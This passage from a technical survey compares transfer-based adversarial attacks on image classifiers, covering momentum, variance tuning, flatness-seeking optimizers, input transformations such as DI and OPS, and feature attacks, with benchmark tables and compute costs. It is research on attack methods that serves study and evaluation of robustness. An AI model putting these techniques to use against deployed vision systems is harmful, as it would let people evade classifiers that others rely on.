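Transfer with all three optimizers peaks within about ten iterations and can then decline. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern on three other surrogates, and also against ViT and PubDef. Most earlier papers missed it because their attacks stopped at ten iterations.

The overfitting account predicts this decline, because once the image fools the surrogate, further steps can only fit it more closely to that one model. MI and NI also declined with more iterations in targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen wrong label, although their success rates never exceeded 3%. PI was the exception and kept improving, to 9.4% on average.

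An attacker can't see how the success rate on the victim model changes with each iteration, so they can't know the best stopping point in advance. Suya and colleagues make this point in *SoK*, where they re-ran 20 attacks for the same running time, 30 minutes per batch of images, instead of the same number of iterations. Most attacks gained from the extra iterations. For momentum on its own, stopping after ten iterations is a sensible default, but it comes from experiments in which the researchers could see the victims' answers.

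TA-Bench runs everything for 100 iterations, so its results for momentum, NI and PI without transformations come from well past the peak that Zhao and colleagues found. They may therefore understate what these optimizers can do. Results with the strong back-end may not have this problem, since random transformations make it harder to keep fitting the surrogate, but Li and colleagues didn't publish curves that would settle this.

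### Later optimizers that didn't beat momentum

Some newer optimizers scored no better than plain momentum in 2026. AI-FGTM uses Adam, a common optimizer for training networks, and replaces the sign function with the smoother hyperbolic tangent. It averaged 36.3%, two points below momentum. PC-I-FGSM uses an existing attack to predict how the image will change, then combines the predicted image with the current one. It tied with momentum at 38.3%, despite computing extra gradients for the prediction. AdaMSI-FGM, which adapts both the momentum and the step size, did better than momentum at 39.9%, but this was about the same as NI's 40.0%.

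AI-FGTM may have performed poorly because it used less of its perturbation budget. Its smoother function moves pixels with weak gradients by less than a full step.

Wang and colleagues single out AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM for failing to beat variance tuning, and see this as a sign of unfair comparisons in the literature. But variance tuning computes about 20 times as many gradients, so losing to it is weak evidence that an optimizer is poorly designed. The result against momentum is stronger evidence against AI-FGTM, because both methods compute one gradient per iteration.

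### What variance tuning adds to an average

Variance tuning (VT) was the first widely used optimizer to average many gradients in each iteration, and the averaging clearly helps. VT scored 52.7% in the 2026 benchmark, 14 points above momentum. It is less clear whether the "variance" part contributes to this gain.

In iteration $k$, VT adds the gradient variance $V$ from the previous image to the current gradient. Writing out $V$ and rearranging gives:

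$$\nabla L(x_k) + V(x_{k-1}) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla L(x_{k-1}+r_i)}_{\text{average around the previous image}} + \underbrace{\nabla L(x_k) - \nabla L(x_{k-1})}_{\text{change since then}}$$

The first part of VT's gradient is a plain average over noisy copies of the previous iteration's image. The second part updates that average by adding the change in gradient between the previous image and the current one. This correction is close to zero when the gradient changes slowly, so VT is then nearly the same as plain averaging. If the gradient changes sharply, which is the problem VT is supposed to solve, the correction brings back two unaveraged gradients.

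Network training uses a similar correction, known as variance reduction, because computing the full average over the training set at every step would take too long. The optimizer computes that average occasionally and corrects it in between. VT computes a fresh average in every iteration anyway, so it could use that average directly. In the formula that Wang and colleagues print, $V$ is computed from the current image, which makes VT exactly a plain average.

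### The mechanisms claimed for IR and TAIG

Two other methods also compute many gradients per iteration but explain their gains differently.

IR, the interaction-reduced attack, comes from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020). It treats the perturbation as a set of patches and asks how much they depend on one another. Let $v(S)$ be the surrogate's loss when the image carries only the patches in $S$. Ignoring the other patches, the interaction between patches $a$ and $b$ is:

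$$I_{ab} = v(\{a,b\}) - v(\{a\}) - v(\{b\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

Suppose the loss is 0.1 with neither patch, 1.1 with either one and 3.1 with both. Each patch adds 1.0 alone, but together they add 3.0, so the interaction is 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0. This extra loss disappears on a victim model that responds to only one of the patches. IR therefore subtracts the average interaction from the loss it maximizes, which favours perturbations whose parts work independently.

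When comparing interactions in single-step and multi-step attacks, the paper gave the single step the combined length of all the small steps, because larger perturbations can't be compared fairly with smaller ones. But this doesn't address a side effect of the IR attack. To estimate interactions, IR removes patches from the perturbation and computes gradients on what is left, so it also trains the perturbation to work with pieces missing, whatever effect the penalty itself has.

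TAIG, from *Transferable Adversarial Attack based on Integrated Gradients* (2022), uses a technique for explaining a model's decisions. Integrated gradients assign each pixel $j$ a share of the model's output by adding up gradients along a path from a reference image $r$, usually black, to the actual image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - r_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(r+\eta(x-r)\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\eta$$

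Here $f$ is the score for one class. TAIG alters the pixels that support the correct class to weaken that support, on the assumption that other models rely on them too.

With a black reference, the images along a straight path are darkened copies $\eta x$ of the original. The factor in front of the integral becomes $x_j$, which is never negative, so it can't flip the sign. An attack that keeps only the sign therefore takes the same step as one that averages the gradients over darkened copies, except where a pixel is black. This averaging is very close to the scaling transformation (SI). A second version, TAIG-R, takes a random path instead of a straight one, which amounts to adding noise to the copies.

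The TAIG paper did try to match compute by giving SI and LinBP (a method that changes how gradients flow back through the surrogate) as many gradient calculations as its own attack. The extra gradients helped both methods slightly, but TAIG-R still outperformed them. However, SI doesn't add noise, so the comparison doesn't show whether TAIG-R's advantage came from integrated gradients or from its random path.

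### Plain averaging beat all three

TA-Bench's matched controls supply the missing test. Each one averages as many gradients as the method it imitates, but drops the idea that was supposed to explain the gain:

| Method | Claimed source of the gain | What the control averages over |
|---|---|---|
| VT | Correcting the gradient by its variance | Copies with uniform noise |
| IR | Penalizing interactions between patches | Copies with random patches of the perturbation dropped |
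| TAIG | Following integrated gradients | Copies with scaling and uniform noise |

All three controls reduced the victim models' average accuracy more than the methods they imitated did, so the simpler attacks were stronger. They were also stronger when Li and colleagues capped the total size of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. Li and colleagues concluded that input augmentation and averaging may account for most of these methods' effectiveness.

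The algebra above also counts against VT's explanation, since VT's correction either does almost nothing or adds noise. The case against IR's explanation is weaker. A perturbation that still works with half its patches missing can't depend much on combinations of patches, so the control probably reduces interactions too. The theory linking interactions to transfer could therefore be right even though an explicit penalty is unnecessary. For TAIG, the control suggests that using a model's explanation of its decision adds nothing beyond averaging the gradients used to compute that explanation.

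The settings and the averaging leave some room for doubt. Li and colleagues kept the original papers' settings for VT, IR and TAIG, but tuned the key setting of many other methods for each surrogate. VT normally runs for ten iterations, and a correction that doesn't help after 100 might still help after ten. The noise may also differ, since VT normally draws it from a range of 1.5 times the budget in each direction, while TA-Bench's standard noise covers only one times the budget. An average over ten surrogates could also hide one or two on which the original method wins.

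In TransferAttackEval, the extra gradients improved transfer only slightly. Zhao and colleagues ran VT's noise averaging without momentum, using five copies for 50 iterations, or 250 gradients per image. It beat PI, which needs only ten gradients, by 3.3 points on DenseNet-121, 4.8 on VGG-19, 1.1 on Inception-v3 and 2.6 on ViT.

### Looking for flat regions

The strongest optimizers in the 2026 benchmark also sample the neighbourhood of the image, but they do so to find a region where the loss is flat. When networks are trained, solutions in flat regions, where small changes to the weights make little difference to the loss, tend to work better on new data. By analogy, an adversarial image in a flat region should transfer better. If the loss stays high all around the image, a victim whose loss surface is slightly displaced from the surrogate's will probably misclassify it too.

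Reverse Adversarial Perturbation (RAP, 2022) maximizes the lowest loss it can find near the image. With its usual settings, it runs for 400 iterations and adds a ten-step inner search to each of the last 300, so it computes about 3,400 gradients per image. It averaged 53.6% in 2026, barely more than VT.

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, proposed a cheaper approach called PGN, for "penalizing gradient norm". A flat region has small gradients, so PGN maximizes the loss minus a penalty on the size of the gradient:

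$$L(x') - \lambda\,\|\nabla L(x')\|_2$$

where $x'$ is a random point near the current image. Following the slope of the penalty requires second derivatives, which are slow to compute. PGN estimates them by comparing two ordinary gradients, one at $x'$ and one a small step downhill, at $x' + \alpha v$ with $v = -\nabla L(x')/\|\nabla L(x')\|_2$:

$$\nabla L(x') + \lambda\,\nabla^2 L(x')\,v \;\approx\; (1-\delta)\,\nabla L(x') + \delta\,\nabla L(x'+\alpha v), \qquad \delta = \lambda/\alpha$$

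PGN's penalty becomes a weighted average of two gradients. The default, $\delta = 0.5$, weights them equally. PGN computes this average at 20 random points in each of ten iterations.

Ge and colleagues tested the estimate by adding the penalty to I-FGSM on Inception-v3. The success rate against Inception-v4 rose from 27.8% to 39.2% with exact second derivatives and to 37.9% with the estimate. For 1,000 images, I-FGSM took 52 seconds, the estimate took 96 and the exact version took 470. The estimate therefore works well as a shortcut. But both versions also took their gradients at a random neighbour of the image, whereas I-FGSM takes them at the image itself, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of flatness.

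In the 2026 table, PGN scored 70.6%, while GNP, which penalizes the gradient norm in much the same way but doesn't average over 20 neighbours, scored 43.6%. The penalty without this sampling beat momentum by about five points, and the penalty with it by about 32. The two might reinforce each other, but sampling accounts for a large part of the gain.

MEF ("maximin expected flatness") is the best optimizer in the table, at 77.5%. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling* (Qiu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) introduced its first version under another name. MEF searches for a neighbourhood where the loss is high on average and varies little. Before taking the gradient at each random sample, it moves the sample slightly towards a less favourable point, so that the attack optimizes for something close to the worst case. Finding that point would normally require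 computing extra gradients, but MEF reuses those from earlier iterations.

The explicit flatness term has very little weight in practice. Qiu and colleagues multiply the penalty on variation by the step size divided by the number of iterations, which is about 0.0006 when pixel values range from 0 to 1. When they raised this weight, most victim models became harder to fool.

Moving the samples matters more, even though the move is only 0.15 times the budget, about 2.4 levels, and the random noise spans 32 levels in each direction. The move follows gradients, while the effects of random changes on the loss largely cancel out. Success rose as the researchers lengthened the move to 0.15 times the budget and fell sharply beyond 0.2 times. Shortening the move to zero turns the attack into ordinary sampling without reducing the number of gradients it uses, so the rise in success is good evidence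 that the move itself helps.

It's less clear why it helps. Qiu and colleagues' default version shifts each sample along the difference between the last two gradients, so it partly follows the latest gradient uphill. They chose it because it transferred better than moving straight against the latest gradient, the simpler rule that the worst-case argument most directly supports.

Flatness alone can't be enough for transfer. A photograph that the surrogate classifies with near certainty usually sits in a flat region too, but the loss there is close to zero. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) points out that every attack in this group has to keep the loss high while it looks for a flat region. Ge et al. and Qiu et al. both acknowledge that they have no theory of why flatness should improve transfer.

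### What the extra gradients buy

The next table shows how many gradients each attack computes and its 2026 score. The gradient counts assume ten iterations and the attacks' usual settings, with MEF's taken from its first version. EMI, from the same line of research as PI, averages the gradients at 11 points along the previous iteration's direction. The last column excludes ResNet-50, the surrogate.

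| Attack | Gradients per image | Published average, 13 models | Average without the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 10 | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| GNP | About 20 | 43.6% | 38.9% |
| EMI | About 110 | 54.7% | 50.9% |
| VT | About 210 | 52.7% | 48.8% |
| MEF | 200 | 77.5% | 75.7% |
| PGN | 400 | 70.6% | 68.2% |

VT seems inefficient here, since EMI does slightly better with about half the gradients. MEF and VT use almost the same amount of computation, so computation doesn't explain MEF's lead. MEF also beats PGN with half the gradients. PGN's lead over VT is harder to interpret because PGN uses nearly twice the computation. Qiu and colleagues found the same ordering in their own tests. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, MEF's first version fooled Inception-v3 on 90.2% of images, PGN on 86.8% and VT on 73.5%.

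Original papers are a less reliable basis for comparing methods this close together, since even a baseline's score can differ between papers. When attacking Inception-v3 from Inception-v4, RAP succeeded on 85.3% of images in Ge and colleagues' tests but only 70.2% in Qiu and colleagues'. The two groups used slightly different step sizes, but their results for PGN and VT on the same pair of models agree to within half a point.

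Even when the number of gradients is matched, we can't conclude that flatness explains the gains, because these attacks also sample more widely than VT. At a budget of 16/255, VT's noise reaches 24 levels in each direction, MEF's 32 and PGN's 48. Ge and colleagues found that PGN's success against normally trained models rose as the range widened, up to 48 levels, so some of the advantage over VT may come simply from the wider range.

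Ge and colleagues came closest to a control for PGN when they varied $\delta$. At $\delta = 0$ the penalty disappears and PGN becomes plain averaging over 20 widely scattered neighbours. Success improved as $\delta$ rose to 0.5, but at 0.5 each neighbour contributes two gradients instead of one. A fair control would average over 40 neighbours with the same noise range and no penalty.

TA-Bench did not test PGN or MEF under its matched controls, and no study in this group has added either method to TA-Bench's strong back-end. That back-end already contains random noise and three other transformations, so adding PGN or MEF to it would be a demanding test of whether searching for flat regions adds anything beyond randomness that needs less computation.

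## Did newer input transformations beat the earliest ones?

Resizing, shifting or darkening an image can stop an attack from fitting the surrogate too closely, as can sampling random neighbours of the image. DI, the first of these transformations to become popular, beat four later ones when Zhao and colleagues gave all five the same number of input copies. Several newer transformations score higher than DI in the 2026 benchmark, and OPS has the highest average of any untargeted attack there, but the newer methods often compute many more gradients for each image.

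### What DI, TI, SI and Admix do to an image

**DI** ("diverse inputs") comes from *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018). In each iteration, with probability $p$, the attack resizes the image to a random size and pads it randomly with black. Otherwise it uses the image unchanged. If it shrinks a 224-pixel image to 210 pixels, the image can sit in 15 × 15 = 225 positions inside the black frame, so DI shifts the picture as well as resizing it. Raising $p$ tends to improve success on hidden models and reduce it on the surrogate. The DI paper also tried rotation and flipping, but resizing with padding transferred best.

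**TI** ("translation-invariant") only shifts the image, by up to two pixels in each direction in TransferAttackEval and up to three in TA-Bench.

**SI** ("scale-invariant") darkens the picture by multiplying every pixel value by a constant. The usual version makes a series of copies, each with half the pixel values of the one before, and averages their gradients. With five copies, a pixel value of 200 becomes 200, 100, 50, 25 and 12.5.

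**Admix** adds a faint copy of a photograph from another class to the input image but keeps the input's label. With the usual mixing factor of 0.2, adding a pixel value of 100 to one of 150 gives 150 + 0.2 × 100 = 170. The original version of Admix also makes darkened copies of the mixture, as SI does.

DI and TI move the image's contents around, while SI, Admix and the random noise in variance tuning (VT) change the pixel values in place.

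### The test with equal copies

An attack can use $N$ randomly transformed copies of the image in each iteration and average their gradients:

$$\bar g_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\nabla_x L\big(f(T_n(x_k)),y\big)$$

Each random draw $T_n$ adds noise to the gradient. If the draws are independent, averaging over $N$ copies divides the typical size of that noise by $\sqrt N$, which is about 2.2 for five copies and 4.5 for 20. All five transformations can benefit from this, not only the newer ones that were designed to use several copies.

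Zhao and colleagues show how much this matters with images crafted on Inception-v3 and tested on ResNet-50:

| Attack | Input copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DI | 1 | 65.38% |
| VT | 20 | 68.62% |
| DI | 20 | 76.46% |

In the first two rows, adding noise (VT) appears to work better than resizing (DI) by about three points. When both use 20 copies, DI leads by almost eight points. The extra copies raised DI's success rate by 11 points, more than three times VT's apparent lead.

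The next table gives their main results, with five copies for every transformation and ResNet-50 as the surrogate. They tested only each method's core technique, so they ran Admix without its darkened copies. The last column is their measure of input diversity, explained below.

| Transformation | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Input diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (PGD) | 79.6% | 72.7% | 43.6% | 21.2% | – |
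| DI | 99.0% | 99.1% | 69.8% | 36.9% | 0.23 |
| TI | 96.9% | 96.1% | 63.0% | 34.5% | 0.0017 |
| SI | 93.8% | 85.6% | 61.8% | 29.5% | 0.00039 |
| VT (noise only) | 95.4% | 92.5% | 67.1% | 35.9% | 0.000091 |
| Admix | 86.7% | 83.5% | 53.4% | 26.5% | −0.035 |

Of the five transformations, DI had the highest success rate on all four victim models and Admix had the lowest, though Admix still beat PGD on all four. Larger perturbations don't explain DI's lead, because its peak signal-to-noise ratio of 28.0 decibels is almost the same as PGD's.

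Zhao and colleagues conclude that DI and TI always perform best, but their results support this less well for TI, which VT beats by 4.1 points on Inception-v3 and 1.4 on ViT. When they halved the perturbation budget to 8/255, TI beat VT on all four victim models, and DI's lead over VT on DenseNet-121 grew from 3.6 points to 14.9. That lead grew partly because the success rates were no longer close to 100%. Halving the budget also halves the range of VT's noise but doesn't change how much DI resizes images.

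### Does input diversity explain the ranking?

The usual explanation for these results is that more varied inputs give better transfer. Zhao and colleagues measured variety as the change each transformation makes to the model's score for its top prediction, averaged over 5,000 images and ten runs. DI ranks highest on both variety and transfer, and Admix ranks lowest on both.

Between the extremes, diversity explains success rates poorly. TI's diversity is about 19 times VT's, but their average success rates over the four victims are nearly equal (72.6% for TI and 72.7% for VT). SI's diversity is about four times VT's, yet SI loses to VT on every victim. The sizes of the differences don't match either. DI's diversity is 135 times TI's, but its average success rate is less than four percentage points higher.

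The measure is also flawed because it averages signed changes. A transformation that raises the score on half of the images and lowers it equally on the other half would have a diversity of zero, however much it altered them. Ranked by absolute size, Admix's −0.035 would put it second, well above TI. That negative value may reflect whether the altered image still looks like its original class more than it reflects diversity. Zhao and colleagues make this point themselves, arguing that Admix is a poor choice because a transformation is supposed to preserve the label.

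Applying DI more often can help or hurt transfer, depending on the surrogate. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) ran a ten-iteration momentum attack with a budget of 16/255 and varied only the surrogate and the probability of applying DI. With a standard ResNet-50 as the surrogate, going from never to always applying DI raised the average success rate against four victims by 14.9 points. With an adversarially trained surrogate, the same change lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7%, with losses ranging from about five points on Inception-v3 to 16 on ConvNeXt.

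Jiang and Chen suggest that resizing has two opposing effects. It pushes the gradient away from its original direction by a similar amount on both kinds of surrogate, but it also averages out random variation in the gradient. Resizing helps more than it hurts on standard networks because their gradients are noisy, whereas adversarially trained networks have smoother gradients with little noise to remove. Resizing mattered about four times as much as the shifting that comes with it. Jiang and Chen measured both the change in direction and the averaging, but they offer the trade-off only as a candidate explanation. The pattern nearly disappeared on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, where the effects were at most 1.5 points.

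### Do transformations add up?

TA-Bench is the best test of whether an attacker who already uses several transformations should add another, because its strong back-end came from a search over combinations of transformations. Attacks with more transformations were generally stronger. DI, TI, random noise and dropped patches appear in all ten of the best combinations that Li and colleagues list. This is also true when the cap is on the total size of the perturbation.

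SI and Admix were the exceptions. As mentioned earlier, adding either one to the best combination made it slightly weaker, which Li and colleagues blame on too much distortion. The results for individual surrogates complicate this explanation:

| Surrogate | Victim accuracy, strong back-end | Victim accuracy with SI added |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 35.70% | 42.92% |
| ViT-B | 32.74% | 36.74% |
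| ConvNeXt-B | 33.64% | 32.47% |
| MLP-Mixer | 46.60% | 44.30% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 52.98% | 44.00% |

SI weakened the attack with seven of the ten surrogates and strengthened it with the three at the bottom of this table. (The ten results average 43.28%, slightly more than the 43.12% in the paper's text.) It lowered the result by seven points with ResNet-50 but raised it by nine with EfficientNetV2-M, so the conclusion of a single-surrogate test would have depended on which surrogate was used. For at least some networks, then, darkening isn't too much distortion. SI by itself also helped more with EfficientNetV2-M than with any other surrogate, so that network's architecture or training seems to make darkened images unusually useful for the attack.

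SI and Admix might still be useful in combinations despite the small average loss. Li and colleagues didn't tune the settings, and milder scaling or dropping fewer patches might have turned the loss into a gain. They also drew only one darkened copy at random in each iteration to save computation, whereas SI and Admix normally average several.

### Why Admix beats DI in 2026

In the 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues ran each method with its own settings, so Admix averages several copies, including darkened ones, while DI uses one. This may explain why Admix averages 56.6% there and DI 49.6%, although DI did better in the equal-copies test. VT also beats DI in the 2026 benchmark, by 52.7% to 49.6%. In the example above, 20-copy VT led single-copy DI by almost the same three-point margin.

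The diversity ensemble method (DEM) is the closest method in the 2026 benchmark to DI with more copies. Zou, Pan and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Resized-Diverse-Inputs*. It averages the gradients of several resized and padded copies, each with a different resizing factor. DEM scores 68.1%, well above both Admix and VT. This agrees with the equal-copies test, although some of DEM's 18.5-point lead over DI may come from its wider range of sizes.

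The table ranks every input transformation that Wang and colleagues tested. They added nearly all of these to a momentum attack, which is shown in the last row. The right-hand column excludes the surrogate model.

| Attack | What it does to the image | Published average, 13 models | Average without the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | Adds noise and applies random chains of transformations | 91.2% | 90.4% |
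| L2T | Learns which transformations to use during the attack | 76.4% | 74.5% |
| DeCoWA | Warps it like a rubber sheet | 74.4% | 72.9% |
| BSR | Shuffles and rotates blocks | 74.0% | 71.9% |
| STM | Mixes in a version in another visual style | 73.0% | 70.9% |
| SIA | Transforms each block differently | 71.1% | 68.8% |
| SSM | Randomly rescales its frequency components | 68.7% | 66.3% |
| DEM | Resizes and pads several copies | 68.1% | 65.5% |
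| AITL | Uses a trained network to choose a combination | 68.1% | 66.0% |
| MFI | Adds fine detail from other images | 67.8% | 65.6% |
| US-MM | Scales it and mixes in other classes with a mask | 63.9% | 60.9% |
| Admix | Mixes in a faint second image | 56.6% | 53.0% |
| PAM | Blends it towards plain colours | 55.8% | 52.1% |
| DI | Resizes and pads one copy | 49.6% | 45.6% |
| SI | Darkens it | 47.9% | 43.5% |
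| MaskBlock | Hides blocks in turn | 41.8% | 36.9% |
| ATTA | Imitates the most damaging transformation with a trained network | 40.2% | 35.3% |
| LPM | Hides regions chosen by a search | 39.7% | 34.8% |
| TI | Stands in for shifting by blurring the gradient | 38.8% | 33.9% |
| Momentum | Nothing | 38.3% | 33.1% |

Seven of the later methods have a lower published average than DEM: MFI, US-MM, Admix, PAM, MaskBlock, ATTA and LPM. The last three also score below single-copy DI. MFI matches DEM if the average excludes the surrogate. AITL ties with DEM, and SSM beats it by 0.6 points. SIA, STM, BSR, DeCoWA, L2T and OPS clearly improve on DEM.

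PAM shows that averaging more copies isn't enough. Darkening an image moves it along a straight path towards black, and *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Samples by Path-Augmented Method* (2023) adds paths towards other plain colours. Three possible values for each of the red, green and blue channels give $3^3 = 27$ paths. PAM ranks the paths by how well they transfer on a separate set of images and combines the best ones. Using more paths improves transfer but takes more computation. PAM beats SI by eight points but loses to DEM by 12.

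### Why TI does so badly when it blurs the gradient

TI came close to DI in Zhao and colleagues' TransferAttackEval, but barely beat momentum alone in Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark. The first used a version of TI that shifts the image at random, while the second used the original shortcut, which blurs the gradient instead.

The shortcut exists to save computation. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 7 × 7 = 49 versions of the image, each of which needs its own gradient. The TI paper replaced their weighted average with a single gradient:

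$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,\nabla_x L\big(f(S_{ij}x),y\big)\;\approx\; W * \nabla_x L\big(f(x),y\big)$$

Here $S_{ij}$ shifts the image by $i$ and $j$ pixels, $w_{ij}$ are weights that favour small shifts, and $W *$ blurs the gradient with the same weights. The approximation assumes that the gradient with respect to the shifted image has the same pattern, in the same place, as the gradient with respect to the original.

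But image classifiers respond similarly to an object wherever it appears. When the object moves three pixels to the right, much of the gradient pattern should move with it. The attack then moves the gradient back to match the original image, which cancels the shift. In a network that ignored position completely, averaging over real shifts would therefore leave the gradient unchanged, while blurring it would still remove the fine detail.

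In the three-pixel example, the first gradient was 0.8, −0.4 and 0.3. Blurring it with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ changes the middle value to 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.075 = 0.075. Because the sign is now positive, the attack moves the middle pixel up, whereas the surrogate's original gradient would have moved it down.

Li and colleagues also found that real shifts worked better. In 2026, TI averaged 31.1% on the seven undefended victims other than the surrogate, while momentum alone averaged 34.3%, so the blurring made the attack worse. TI's overall average is slightly higher than momentum's only because smoother perturbations do better against some defences.

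### How the leading transformations work

DI, TI and SI transform the whole image uniformly, so an eye stays above the mouth and both change size together. Several of the methods that beat DEM break up this arrangement. **SIA** (the structure invariant attack) cuts the image into blocks and applies a randomly chosen transformation to each. **BSR** (block shuffle and rotation) shuffles the blocks and rotates them. In 2018, rotating the whole image did worse than resizing it, so rotating block by block, or combining rotation with shuffling, seems to help.

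Different networks rely on different regions of an image to recognise an object. BSR's stated aim is to make these regions more consistent across models, so that the perturbation disrupts more than the region the surrogate relies on most. **DeCoWA** (the deformation-constrained warping attack) has a similar aim, and stretches and bends the image within limits that prevent too much distortion. The warping makes the attack less reliable on the surrogate itself, where DeCoWA succeeds on 92.6% of images and DI on 98.7%. The DI paper described the same trade-off for its probability $p$.

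**STM** (the style transfer method) does not change the image's layout. It uses a separate network to redraw the image in another style, then mixes the result with the original. The attacker has to run this network as well as the surrogate.

**L2T** ("learning to transform") adjusts its choice of transformations as the attack proceeds. In *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024), each iteration has three steps:

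1. The attack draws several combinations of operations from a fixed pool, using a set of sampling probabilities.
2. It computes gradients through these combinations and updates the adversarial image.
3. It changes the sampling probabilities by gradient ascent, then starts the next iteration with the new ones.

Choosing the best sequence of transformations in advance would be much harder, because each choice affects the image the next one acts on. L2T approximates that search with one small update per iteration. It leads DeCoWA by two points in the 2026 benchmark. DeCoWA and BSR are 0.4 points apart, too close to rank on 1,000 images.

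SIA and BSR also average the gradients of several transformed images in each iteration. Wang and colleagues recommend that future papers report how much computation each attack uses, but their tables don't include it. None of these benchmarks tests DI or DEM with the same number of copies as SIA, BSR, DeCoWA or L2T. DEM is the best available check on whether the newer transformations beat DI for reasons other than extra copies, and they beat DEM by three to nine points when the surrogate is excluded.

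### OPS and its cost

OPS, which consists largely of older parts, beats L2T by almost 15 points. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a pool of basic operations that includes common data augmentations, SI's scaling and DI's resizing with padding. It joins these operations into random chains of different lengths. Ten operations give 100 chains of length two and 1,000 of length three, so OPS draws the same number from each chosen length. This way, long chains, which distort images heavily, don't dominate the sample.

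In each iteration, OPS also draws random noise of several sizes. It adds each noise sample to the image, applies a fresh set of chains to the result, and averages all the gradients, including the untransformed image's. It then takes an ordinary momentum step. TA-Bench's strong back-end similarly combines noise with several old transformations but uses only one random version of the image per iteration.

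Guo and colleagues describe this as augmenting the model rather than the image. A surrogate with a transformation in front of it is a slightly different model, as Lin and colleagues had already argued for SI. The new paper adds a formal argument that the victims lie close to the surrogate in the space of all possible models, so that sampling the surrogate's neighbourhood approximates attacking the victims. Its definition of distance makes this much weaker than it sounds:

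$$d(h_1,h_2) = |F(h_1) - F(h_2)|$$

$F(h)$ is model $h$'s average loss on ordinary images. Two models with the same loss are at distance zero even if they make completely different mistakes and have unrelated gradients. Any two accurate classifiers are thus close by this measure, even if attacks hardly transfer between them. The support for OPS therefore comes from its experimental results.

Its cost depends on how many samples it draws. With $T$ iterations, $N_e$ noise samples and $N_p$ chains for each noise sample, the number of gradient evaluations per image is

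$$T\,(N_e N_p + 1)$$

For ten iterations, this gives:

| Noise samples | Chains per noise sample | Gradient evaluations per image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 (plain momentum) |
| 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 5 | 5 | 260 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,010 |
| 30 | 30 | 9,010 |

Guo and colleagues tested this whole range with ResNet-18 as the surrogate and ViT as the victim. They report success rates for five settings, from fastest to slowest, of 71.2%, 74.6%, 75.3%, 75.0% and 76.3%, so the gains had nearly levelled off. They also report that OPS succeeds more often than earlier attacks and uses less computation, which would mean that its lead doesn't depend on the slowest settings.

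The 2026 average of 91.2% isn't enough to confirm this, because Wang and colleagues give the sample counts only in their published code. If OPS used ten samples of each kind, it would compute about 100 times as many gradients as the single-copy version of DI, which scored 49.6%, and about ten times as many as TA-Bench's back-end.

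## Did attacks on internal features keep their advantage over a stronger baseline?

Feature attacks change the image's internal representation inside the surrogate instead of directly targeting its class scores. When Li and colleagues added them to plain I-FGSM, the best one, NAA, lowered the victims' accuracy by 19 percentage points. On TA-Bench's strong back-end, that average gain disappeared, and adding FIA, which many later feature attacks build on, weakened the attack. Two newer feature attacks, BFA and P2FA, score far above momentum in the 2026 benchmark, but none of the four large benchmarks tests them on a strong back-end.

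### Pushing features away from the original

The simplest feature attacks maximize the distance between the adversarial image's features at some layer, $f_l(x')$, and the original's, $f_l(x)$. NRDM (2018) uses this distance at one middle layer and doesn't need the image's label. TAP, from *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (2018), sums the distances over all layers, keeps the cross-entropy loss, and favours smooth perturbations.

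*FDA: Feature Disruptive Attack* (2019) addressed a different problem, which is that attacks on class scores often change the prediction only to a similar class or leave the original label with a fairly high probability. FDA tries to do more damage by disrupting the features at every layer, lowering activations (feature values) that are above average and raising those that are below.

A plain distance doesn't distinguish changes that help the attack from changes that hurt it. Strengthening a feature that supports the label "dog" increases the distance just as much as weakening it, but also makes the surrogate more confident that the image shows a dog.

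### Extending a change that already works

ILA, the intermediate-level attack (2019), avoids this problem by starting from a finished adversarial image $x^*$, made with I-FGSM for example. That image shows which way the features have to move, and ILA then moves them as far as possible in the same direction:

$$\max_{x'}\;\big(f_l(x')-f_l(x)\big)\cdot\big(f_l(x^*)-f_l(x)\big)$$

ILA++ (2020) also uses the images that the first attack passed through on its way to $x^*$. It records how far the features had moved at each iteration and how high the loss was, then fits a linear model that predicts the loss from the features. The attack maximizes this prediction. (The 2026 benchmark lists ILA++ as "YAILA".)

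### Weighting features by importance

*Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2021) argued that distorting features indiscriminately leads to changes that only work on the surrogate. Its method, FIA, estimates how much each feature contributes to the correct class and concentrates on the important ones. It hides random pixels in $N$ copies of the original image and averages the gradients of the correct class's score $s_y$ with respect to the features:

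$$w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial s_y(x\odot M_n)}{\partial f_l(x\odot M_n)}$$

Here $M_n$ is a random mask of zeros and ones, and $\odot$ multiplies it with the image pixel by pixel. (FIA also rescales $w$, which doesn't affect its direction.) The attack then minimizes the weighted sum of the features:

$$\min_{x'}\;\sum_j w_j\, f_{l,j}(x')$$

The following example has three features and three masked copies, with made-up numbers.

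| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in the original image | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient, first masked copy | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Gradient, second masked copy | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Gradient, third masked copy | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Weight (average gradient) | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

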